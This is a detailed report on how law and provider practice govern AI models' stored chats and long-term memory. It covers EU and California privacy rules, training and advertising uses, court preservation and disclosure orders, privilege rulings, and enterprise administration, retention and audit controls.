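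Supporters mainly argue that the measures will cut costs and make the law clearer. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, said they will "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). His colleague Helen McEntee promised to do this while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The governments can point out that AI companies already rely on legitimate interests, though with some legal doubt, and that the Council rejected the Commission's attempt to narrow the definition of personal data.

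The privacy group noyb, which brought the birthday complaint, calls the text a "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It argues that the text would automatically treat a company's interest as overriding the user's, even for people who have never been its customers and for chats from years ago. It also says the added safeguards only repeat duties that already apply.

The two readings differ on whether companies would still have to weigh their interests against the user's. Cornelißen thinks they would, because the article refers to the legitimate-interests basis, which includes that test. This seems the more natural reading, but noyb has a point about the practical effect. If a regulator doubted that a memory feature served a legitimate interest, the provider could cite an article written for AI. The regulator could then win only by showing that the user's interests outweighed the provider's.

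None of this is law. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* says that Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council. Parliament was due to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. That date may slip. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation, reported on December 7 in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The governments are also divided. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb says that Germany supported it.

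### California

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, "psychological trends", behaviour, attitudes or abilities. That list comes close to describing ChatGPT's memory summary. In a 2022 opinion, which doesn't bind the courts, the state's attorney general said that people can ask to see such inferences even if the business generated them internally. The business doesn't have to reveal the trade secrets behind them.

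The law applies to larger for-profit businesses and protects California residents. Its rights look like the GDPR's, with some important differences:

| | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing inferences | Yes, if they relate to the person | Yes, if they go into a profile |
| Correcting errors | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion | Data from any source, with exceptions | Information collected from the person, with exceptions |
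| Sensitive information | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed, but people can limit some uses |
| Usual time to answer | One month | 45 days |

The deletion rule matters most for memory. A Californian can have a chat deleted because the company collected it from them, but it is much less certain that they can make the company delete what it inferred from the chat. They could ask the company to correct a false inference, and it may sometimes choose to delete the inference instead. Correction doesn't help with an inference that is true but unwelcome, such as a correct guess about an illness, so the person may have no way to get it deleted.

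In California, the father could ask OpenAI to show him the note about ibuprofen and correct any mistake in it, if the company could verify his identity and find the note. But the law's basic right to deletion doesn't seem to cover the note, because OpenAI collected the information from his child rather than from him.

California's statute is clearer than the GDPR about model weights. Since January 2025, it has provided that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. European regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. The difference matters less for a memory store, which contains personal data under any interpretation.

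### Enforcement

No regulator or court in the EU or California appears to have published a decision specifically about an AI assistant's long-term memory. One of the closest cases is Italy's €5 million fine in 2025 against Luka, the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot that remembers its users. The Italian authority objected to the lack of a proper legal basis, an inadequate privacy notice and missing age checks. It did not rule on which memories Replika could keep, or on whether users could see what the chatbot had inferred about them.

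## Who else can use or demand the stored memory?

A record of what someone has told an assistant over two years is also useful to others. The provider may want to use it to train a model, look for signs of danger or choose advertisements. The police, or the other side in a lawsuit, may want it as evidence. Users can turn off some of the provider's uses in their settings, but a court order can cover chats they thought they had deleted.

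### Training

OpenAI can train on personal chats and saved memories when the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, which it is by default. Business accounts are excluded by default.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic began asking people with personal Claude accounts whether it could train on their chats. The switch was set to yes by default, and Anthropic said that if people left it on, it would keep their chats for up to five years. Google can train on Gemini chats while Keep Activity is on, which is also the default for adults. Both companies have told business customers that they don't train general models on customers' content without permission.

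The difference is partly commercial, since few companies would put contracts and code into a system that might learn from them. It is also partly legal, because training on a customer's memory store would normally make the provider a data controller.

Agents that read a user's email also read messages from people who never chose any setting. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies. On December 4, 2026, it announced that several companies had planned to train on private messages that agents and similar tools had extracted, but had since committed not to. The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and says it breaches the GDPR. Several companies also made commitments about special-category data, such as health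 records from a connected app, but talks on that continue.

The DPC's statement covered only training. An agent can still read an email from the user's sister about her divorce, save a note about it and use the note months later. The DPC was concerned that people like the sister probably don't know about the agent, but it didn't say whether a provider may store what they wrote.

It is also unclear whether the commitment covers the note itself. A company could argue that "User's sister is getting divorced" is a saved memory and no longer a private communication. That argument looks weak, because the note carries the same information. But outsiders can't check, because the DPC's statement doesn't name the companies or give the wording of their commitments.

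### Advertising and human review

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. The company said it would match ads to the current conversation and, for users who allowed personalisation, to past chats. It excluded the business plans and said advertisers would not see chats or memories. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would stay ad-free. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with Meta AI to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea.

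Advertisers can learn about users without seeing the stored notes. If an assistant shows an ad only to people whose memories mention a new baby, anyone who clicks on it reveals that detail to the advertiser.

People may also read stored chats. Google's reviewers read some Gemini chats from personal accounts, but Google says people don't review Workspace customers' chats for training without permission. Anthropic says its staff don't see chats by default, but may look at them to enforce its usage rules. OpenAI's help pages have said that authorised staff and contractors may look at personal chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user opts out, improve its models. The permitted reasons are narrower for its main business plans.

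In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI had misled them about who reads their chats. They allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI can cite its help pages, but the case may depend on whether ordinary users would have understood from them that a stranger might read their chats.

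### Safety checks when memory is off

Even when a user turns off memory in ChatGPT, safety features may still use limited earlier context in rare, high-risk situations, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. These features use notes that OpenAI calls "safety summaries".

The reason is much the same as OpenAI's reason for monitoring agents. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a message can seem harmless on its own but worrying as part of a pattern across conversations. For example, a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is more worrying if the same person wrote about suicide the night before.

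The objection is that a user who switches memory off has made a clear choice, and these notes concern what many people least want a company to record. In Europe, a note that someone may be suicidal would be health data. The notes can also be wrong, so a novelist who researches poisonings might get guarded answers for weeks without learning why.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reports that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries do little harm to ordinary answers, but it doesn't show whether people accept being remembered in this way. The work currently covers self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may extend it to biology and cybersecurity. The case for an exception is strong when a life may be at risk, but it would be weaker for a biology student whose questions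 only resemble a dangerous pattern.

A mass shooting in Canada shows why providers are under pressure to look for such patterns. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Survivors and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence. Better notes might not have helped, since notes tied to the first account wouldn't necessarily have carried over to the second.

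AI providers monitor for safety on a very large scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every 9.5 appeals (Anthropic, 2026). In the same period, it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse, mostly after software matched an upload to known material. OpenAI sent 126,597. The companies send these reports without waiting for a police demand.

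### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers joined in. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how it used their work, and found that OpenAI was deleting some of them.

In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still hadn't said whether it would preserve those chats without an order. The publishers had by then argued that the number of deleted conversations was significant.

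Wang's (2025) May 13 order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even to chats that a user had asked OpenAI to delete or that a privacy law required it to delete.

A deleted chat still disappeared from the user's account, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate store instead of erasing the chat within 30 days, as it normally would. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), only a small, audited team of legal and security staff could open that store.

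The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use of the developer interface. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. Developers with a zero-retention agreement were also exempt, because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve. The order therefore covered a small law firm on the Team plan but not a large one on Enterprise.

In its June objection in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented" and said that no evidence in the record justified it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. If so, the remaining chats would understate the infringement, but that is a weak reason to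 keep the deleted chats of everyone who had asked about their health or marriage.

The two sides then agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9, ended it as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts in any region that were linked to nearly 90 web domains the publishers had listed, mostly news sites.

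OpenAI says the remaining data comes from April to September 2025. The range presumably starts in April because chats deleted that month were still awaiting erasure when Wang made her order. So if someone in Ohio deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI still had a copy that October, but it no longer had to keep one for someone in Paris who did the same. OpenAI said it would not hand the remaining chats to anyone "at this time".

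### From keeping logs to handing them over

The publishers did get other chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business accounts and the developer interface. The sample ended months before the preservation order, so it couldn't have included chats from the period the order covered. It presumably consisted mostly of chats that people had left in their accounts.

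OpenAI complied while it appealed, but lost the appeal in January 2026. In March, Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs dating from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that a lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds the allegation that OpenAI deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them. These are one side's claims, but they show that when a provider expects a lawsuit, the deletions it promised its users may later look like destruction of evidence.

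In the Tumbler Ridge case, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered on December 3, 2026 that Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs be made public on December 8, apart from narrow redactions and conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had fought to keep the logs secret, partly by citing the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts when companies may disclose their users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

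That finding could matter in other cases, because the Act is the main reason someone suing a Gmail user can't normally get the emails from Google. But Corley only found that OpenAI had failed to make its case, which is narrower than ruling that the Act can't cover chatbots. The privacy interest was also unusually weak, since the user had died and the press had already reported many of the chats.

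Most private litigants have to be much more specific. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil demands through California courts and asks litigants to identify the account, the period and the categories of records. It tries to notify the user first. If the user is the other party in the lawsuit, OpenAI may object until the litigant has tried to get the chats from the user directly.

### Police and government demands

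OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US authorities the content of an account. A subpoena is enough for details such as a name, email address or payment record. In an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, OpenAI may disclose data without either. It notifies users before disclosing any data, unless the law forbids this or there is an exceptional reason not to.

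Authorities can also ask a provider to preserve an account for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. This could keep the data available even if the user hears about the investigation and starts deleting it.

Government requests to OpenAI for content are few but rising fast. OpenAI received 13 in the second half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026, about eleven times as many.

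| Requests received | Account details | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, which affected 84 accounts, and only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic answered both of its content requests and seven of the 20 requests for account details. It also received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts.

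National security demands are missing from the table because US law lets companies report them only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249, and Anthropic's for all of 2024 was 0 to 99. The table also leaves out material that police take from a suspect's phone or laptop without needing the provider.

### Are chats with an AI system privileged?

The FBI obtained Bradley Heppner's chats with Claude when agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording them. Heppner, a company executive, is accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that he was a target, he used Claude to draft reports on his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers.

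Heppner's lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected his chats with Claude. Judge Rakoff disagreed in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). He wrote that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on chats and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. He also found that Heppner hadn't used Claude to get legal advice from it, though he considered this a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent.

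A second doctrine, work product, protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and that Heppner had written the documents on his own initiative.

Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality is the most open to dispute. Email companies also reserve the right to hand over messages, but people don't generally lose privilege by writing to their lawyer through Gmail. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that it threatens access to legal help through AI. They ask whether a defendant who needs an AI translator would lose the privilege too. Rakoff's other ground, that Claude is not a lawyer, doesn't depend on the privacy policy and is harder to dispute.

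Other courts have been more protective. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs Rakoff's decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a federal court in Michigan treated a litigant's AI-assisted preparation as protected work product. She was representing herself in a civil case, and the civil rules expressly cover material that a party prepares. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported in June that a Texas court had also protected ChatGPT consultations in a commercial dispute.

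The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that Rakoff left open what happens when a lawyer uses the AI, when the tool isn't public, or when the provider has a different privacy policy. A business account might therefore have a stronger claim to privilege than a personal one. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the reasoning applies to some enterprise services, and advises companies to have their lawyers oversee any legal use of AI.

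In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case in Kansas, the judge ruled on December 2, 2026 that giving an AI agent access to confidential files counted as submitting them, according to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026). The court had already set conditions for putting confidential material into AI tools. Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer, let an agent linked to his ChatGPT account work in a folder that held Airbnb's confidential files, and he argued that he had uploaded nothing. The ruling fits how such agents usually work, because a file has to enter the prompt before the model can read it.

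### Orders for chats and orders for memories

All of these disputes concern chats, documents or files, and none of the rulings deals with a demand for derived memory, such as ChatGPT's summary of a user. Wang's preservation order covered "output log data", and the October agreement applied only to the data tables that OpenAI had created for it. A saved memory might appear in the logs when ChatGPT writes it, but neither document mentions memory summaries or embeddings.

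The companies' definitions don't settle whether derived memory, such as a summary of past chats, counts as content. OpenAI's reports define content by examples, such as text or files that go into or come out of its services, and Anthropic's mention prompts and responses. A memory summary is not quite a prompt or a response. But it would be odd if the police needed a warrant for one chat about a user's drinking and only a subpoena for a summary of fifty such chats. The sensible reading is that derived memory counts as content, and a broadly worded warrant for the account would probably cover it.

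An investigator might well prefer the summary to the chats behind it because it is short, brings together remarks from years of conversations, and can outlast those chats. But it is worse evidence than the chats themselves. If a father says his son has started carrying a knife and the assistant saves "User carries a knife", a prosecutor could present the note as the father's statement about himself. A court that admits such a note should also see the original message, but if the user has deleted that chat, the defence may have no way to show the mistake.

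### What keeps a memory out of reach

The surest protection is for the provider to store nothing, which is why the preservation order didn't apply to zero-retention customers. Short retention also helps, because a warrant can't recover data the provider has already deleted. But a preservation request or court order that arrives before the deletion can stop it.

Encryption could let a provider store memories it cannot read. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes storage for business customers in which the customer controls the keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy. Someone who wanted readable text would usually have to go to the customer, who could contest the demand. However, a memory must be decrypted before the model can use it, so the provider's computers handle the readable text at that moment. The protection depends on what the system does with the text afterwards,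 and on whether a court could make the provider change that.

The remaining option is a new legal privilege, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in 2025. He called it "AI privilege" and argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or lawyer. People tell assistants about their illnesses and legal troubles, and some can't afford a professional. Rakoff, citing an essay by Ira Robbins, replied that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship" with someone like a lawyer, who owes duties to the client and can face discipline.

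The Tumbler Ridge case is a reason for caution, because a broad privilege might have kept Van Rootselaar's chats from the families suing OpenAI, protecting the company as well as its user. A narrower privilege could belong to the user alone and lapse when the provider's own conduct is at issue. Even this privilege would restrict only what courts and investigators can obtain, so the provider could still use the chats for training and advertising.

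## What can an organisation control and audit when the provider holds its memory?

An organisation that buys a workspace for its staff gets controls that personal users don't have, such as a single switch that turns memory on or off for everyone and tools for searching what employees have typed. These controls generally work better on chats than on the notes and summaries an assistant makes from those chats. Whatever the settings don't cover has to go into the contract, and the organisation needs a way to check that the provider keeps to it.

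### Switching memory off

In ChatGPT Enterprise, administrators can set memory separately for each role. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* lists two permissions, "Use shared memory" and, nested under it, "Use improved memory". A bank could give improved memory to its marketing staff and withhold it from its traders. OpenAI doesn't explain there what "shared" means. A customer should ask, because members of the smaller ChatGPT Business plan can't share memories with each other.

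An organisation's owners (its top administrators in Claude) decide whether memory is available, and each member decides whether to use it. According to Anthropic, memory is on by default for members of most organisations created on or after October 31, 2026, and off by default in older ones, so two firms on the same plan can have opposite defaults. The owners' setting doesn't affect Claude Tag and Claude Science, which have their own memory, and some projects keep using theirs after owners turn memory off.

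Microsoft 365 Copilot has a control called Enhanced personalization, which is on by default. Administrators can turn it off for some or all users but, according to Microsoft, can't limit the kinds of information Copilot remembers. A company that wants Copilot to remember writing preferences but never client names has to rely on its employees to keep the names out.

Turning memory off doesn't always delete it. In August 2026, if an owner turned off Claude's memory for an organisation, every member's entries were permanently deleted. By November, Anthropic had changed this so that the entries are kept, and Claude can use them again if an owner turns memory back on. An owner can no longer delete everyone's entries by turning memory off by mistake, but an administrator who learned the old rule could turn it off and wrongly report that the entries had been deleted.

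According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, ChatGPT Business deletes members' saved memories when the owner turns memory off. Claude used to do the same. In the same situation, Copilot keeps saved memories but after 30 days deletes what it has inferred from chat history.

### Keeping projects apart

A law firm may want a separate project for each client, with no information passing between them. Claude keeps each project's memory separate from that of other projects. But if the user has memory turned on, Claude can also refer to a project's memory in chats outside any project, and it uses the user's general memory inside the project. To separate a project fully, someone has to turn off "Use account memory" on that project's page. If a lawyer forgets to do this for one client, a detail of that client's case could appear in an unrelated chat.

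OpenAI's project-only memory stops memories from passing into or out of a project. In both products, the separation depends on how people set up each project, so a firm that promises its clients confidentiality has to check each one.

### Retention periods

Claude Enterprise keeps chats indefinitely unless an owner sets a retention period, which must be at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* explains that this period restarts whenever someone opens the chat. Chats in a project follow the project's retention period instead, which is also indefinite by default. A firm that sets a 30-day period for chats but overlooks projects will therefore indefinitely keep every chat its staff have filed in a project.

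When a retention period deletes a chat, the memory entries that Claude made from the chat remain. In organisations with what Anthropic calls the new unified Claude experience, the chat retention period also applies to memory, except project memory. Claude deletes any entry that has not been updated for that long. An entry that Claude keeps revising can outlast the chats behind it, though the system may remove parts of it. These periods do not apply to Managed Agents.

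The retention rules that administrators set in Purview, Microsoft's compliance tool, do not cover Copilot's memory. If a company sets Purview to delete Copilot chats after three months, the memories Copilot has saved for its employees remain. Microsoft offers no separate retention control for them. Microsoft described these limits while the feature was in preview. It expected general availability from mid-September 2026, with existing administrator settings unchanged (Microsoft, 2025).

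The Gemini app keeps chats from work accounts for 18 months by default, as it does for personal accounts, but the administrator can choose a different period or turn history off, according to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*. Even with history off, Google keeps chats for up to 72 hours to provide the service and process feedback (Google, 2025).

### Can administrators read the memories?

Administrators can search Copilot's memories of an employee with the tools they use to find emails for a lawsuit, because Microsoft stores those memories in a hidden folder of the employee's Exchange mailbox. The search covers both saved and inferred memories. The memories share a category with the employee's address book, so an export of the whole category mixes them with the phone numbers of the employee's contacts.

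The owners of an organisation's Claude account can't open or edit a member's memories in the settings. But Anthropic includes memory entries in the organisation's data exports, so an owner who runs an export can apparently read them. Anthropic also has a Compliance API, which companies can use to pull records into their own systems, but its guide to retrieving chats, files and projects lists no way to fetch memory separately (Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*).

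OpenAI says its equivalent tool has returned "memories" since it launched in July 2024. At that time, ChatGPT's memory was the list of saved notes. It isn't clear whether the tool also returns the newer summary, so a customer should ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing. OpenAI keeps the compliance logs for only 30 days, so a company that wants a longer record has to keep downloading them.

Organisations that use Google's Gemini can keep and search their chats in Vault, Google's archive for legal and compliance purposes. It is unclear whether Vault also holds the information Gemini derives from those chats.

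| | Claude Team and Enterprise | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini for Workspace | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have memory | Owner allows it, member chooses | Set by role | Administrators control chat history | On or off for each user |
| Default retention of chats or memory | Indefinite | Set by administrators | 18 months for chats | Saved memories stay until the user deletes them |
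| Derived memory readable by administrators | Through exports | Saved memories, summary unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Main gap in the records | No log of members' edits | Compliance logs last 30 days | Vault rules have to be in place | No log of memory activity |

The last row matters for investigations. Suppose an employee tells Copilot to forget that a supplier offered him a discount, and the company later investigates him for taking bribes. Copilot's memory leaves no entries in the audit log, so the log won't show that the note existed or that he removed it. Claude Enterprise logs when an owner turns memory on or off, but not when a member edits it.

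The companies also treat deleted chats differently. If an employee deletes a Gemini chat that is subject to Vault rules, Google hides it from the employee but keeps it for the employer, according to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*. That help page lists the deletion option as off by default, but Google (2026) announced in June that it would be on, so administrators should check. If an employee deletes a Claude chat, the Compliance API still lists the chat but returns its messages without their content. An employer that may need the text has to export it before the employee deletes the chat.

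### Health data

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and health insurers to sign a business associate agreement with another company before it handles patients' information for them. OpenAI offers this agreement for products such as ChatGPT for Healthcare and for ChatGPT Enterprise with a regulated workspace.

The agreement covers ordinary chats and shared memory but not improved memory, according to OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*. Improved memory is off by default in these workspaces. Administrators can turn it on, but OpenAI tells customers not to enter patient information while using it.

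That instruction is hard to follow because improved memory can use context from past chats. Suppose a nurse uses ChatGPT in January to write discharge letters, which the agreement allows. In March, an administrator gives her role improved memory. Even if she never mentions a patient again, the feature can still draw on her January chats. Project-only memory would limit where the details could turn up, but OpenAI says it doesn't change what the agreement covers. A hospital could reasonably turn the feature on for its press office, but turning it on for anyone who has used ChatGPT for patient care looks unsafe.

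Anthropic is stricter and doesn't offer its new memory to organisations with HIPAA agreements. These organisations lose a useful feature, but their administrators can't turn it on by mistake.

OpenAI's HIPAA agreement for developers covers some features that zero data retention excludes, such as vector stores, if the customer has an arrangement called Modified Retention. The agreement governs how OpenAI protects the patient data it holds, so OpenAI may still store a clinic's data when the clinic uses a "HIPAA eligible" feature.

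### What developer interfaces keep

Companies that build their own software on a provider's models have no workspace settings page. The features their developers call determine what the provider stores. The entries below for Amazon, Google Search and Gemini's cache are as of 2025.

| Feature | How long the provider keeps data | With zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI responses | At least 30 days, unless the customer turns storage off | Works with storage off |
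| OpenAI conversations and vector stores | Until the customer deletes them | Excluded |
| Anthropic Managed Agents | Until the customer deletes the sessions | Excluded, unless the customer hosts them |
| Anthropic Files API | Until the customer deletes the files | Anthropic keeps the files anyway |
| Anthropic's most capable models | 30 days | Only for eligible organisations |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents' session summaries | 1 to 365 days, 30 by default | Only with memory off |
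| Gemini on Google Cloud | Up to 24 hours in a cache | Works with the cache off |
| Gemini answers that use Google Search | 30 days | Excluded |

The Files API overrides a zero-retention agreement because it exists so that developers can reuse a file in later conversations, according to Anthropic.

The agreements also cover less than many buyers might assume. Anthropic's covers eligible developer interfaces and Claude Code, its programming tool, but not the ordinary Claude Enterprise chat assistant. IntuitionLabs, a life sciences consultancy, notes that each new organisation needs its own agreement. If a company with zero retention buys a firm that has a separate Anthropic account, the acquired firm's prompts aren't covered until it has its own agreement.

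A customer that buys an app built on one of these models may be unable to choose how long its data is kept. According to a guide for lawyers from the Illinois ARDC, the state agency that regulates attorneys, the app's maker controls the retention setting. The guide adds that providers often keep logs for abuse monitoring for about 30 days, even when the model itself retains nothing. A buyer should ask about the model and the logs separately.

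It can also be hard to tell which company to ask. Amazon is the processor for a firm that uses Claude through Bedrock. For a firm that uses Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic is the processor and handles the retained data, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Both firms may think they are using Claude through Amazon, but only the Bedrock customer would be right to send Amazon an audit request.

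Anthropic's Compliance API doesn't return prompts or responses from its developer platform (Anthropic), so a company that wants a record of what its software sent to Claude has to keep its own. The API does cover staff sessions in Cowork and Claude Code, through a recent extension that is still in beta (Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*).

### The right to inspect

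Settings show a customer only what the provider has chosen to display. But under Article 28(3)(h) of the GDPR, the customer's contract, as controller, must require the provider, as processor, to supply all the information needed to demonstrate compliance with Article 28. It must also require the provider to "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections", by the customer or an auditor it appoints.

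The GDPR doesn't specify how often a customer may inspect, how much notice it must give or who pays. The European Commission's 2021 standard clauses for these contracts allow audits at reasonable intervals or when there are signs of non-compliance, and the audits may include visits to the processor's premises. The customer may consider the processor's certifications when deciding whether to audit. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the processor may propose an auditor, but the customer makes the final choice and can contest the scope, method and results.

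Financial firms in the EU have stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give both the firm and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", as well as the right to copy relevant documents on site. No other term of the contract may limit these rights. An agent that decides which payments to hold for fraud checks may well support such a function, but an assistant that tidies up meeting notes probably would not.

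DORA also requires every contract for such services to state where the provider will store and process data, and the provider must give notice before changing the location. EU authorities directly oversee the technology companies they designate as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank might prefer to buy Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock for this reason alone.

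### Reports instead of visits

Few customers inspect an AI provider. Standard contracts usually offer them an independent auditor's report instead, typically a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Many contracts allow a customer to inspect the provider only if the report doesn't answer the customer's question, and then at the customer's own expense and on terms agreed beforehand.

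Providers have good reasons to limit customers' own inspections. Every visitor with access to internal systems is a security risk, and an attacker could pose as an auditor. In a shared cloud, different customers' data may sit in the same database with only software keeping them apart, so one customer's inspector could see another's data. Visits also take a lot of staff time. If a provider had 100,000 business customers and one in a hundred made a two-day visit each year, about eight audits would be under way on any working day. One thorough report that every customer can read is cheaper, and the auditor may well be more competent than most customers.

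The customer replies that the report doesn't cover what they need to know. A SOC 2 report can show that the provider restricts access to its servers and reviews who has that access, but it doesn't normally show whether the summary of one client's chats still exists after the firm deleted the chats. The report also covers a past period, and memory products change every few months. Claude's memory switch went from deleting everything to deleting nothing in about three months, so a report on the year to June would describe neither the current product nor its risks.

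Under DORA, the parties can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. Financial firms may also pool their audits, so ten banks could send one team. But for critical functions, the detailed EU rules on these contracts don't let a firm rely indefinitely on certifications and reports alone.

To audit memory, the customer needs a complete list of what the provider holds in the customer's account, including derived data, with dates of creation and deletion. It doesn't usually need to visit the provider's site. The provider's reasons for refusing a visit are much weaker grounds for refusing the list, because the list exposes nobody else's data and costs little to provide once the provider has built the tool.

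A customer can also test deletion by mentioning an invented supplier in a test account, waiting until the assistant has stored the name, deleting the chat and the memory, and asking about the supplier a month later. If the assistant still gives the name, the deletion failed. If it doesn't, the result is less conclusive, because the name could remain in a backup or in an embedding that the question didn't retrieve.

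### Processing in Europe, memory in America

Pillsbury's blog, Internet and Technology Law, describes a company that negotiates for its AI platform to process data only in EU regions. Months later, the model provider turns on a memory feature that stores its data in the United States. Employees notice nothing, and their prompts may still go to an EU server, for example in Frankfurt.

After each chat, though, the system now extracts notes about the company's staff and clients and sends them to the American store. When an employee next asks a question, the notes come back to Frankfurt and go into the prompt. A summary of the chat's important content therefore leaves Europe, even if the original text stays there.

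Whether the provider has broken the contract depends on what the parties meant by "processing". In the GDPR, the word includes storage, so the company can argue that a promise to process only in the EU covers memory too. The provider can reply that the contract listed regions only for running the model. The company has the better argument if the contract adopts the GDPR's definitions, as data processing agreements usually do, but a weaker one if the promise appears only in an order form under a heading such as "inference region".

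The transfer to the United States may still be lawful under the GDPR. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025, allows transfers to certified companies, and the provider might be one. If not, it could use the European Commission's standard contractual clauses. But a processor may transfer personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, and it's hard to see how the company instructed a transfer it didn't know about. If one of the company's administrators turned the feature on, the provider would argue that this was the instruction.

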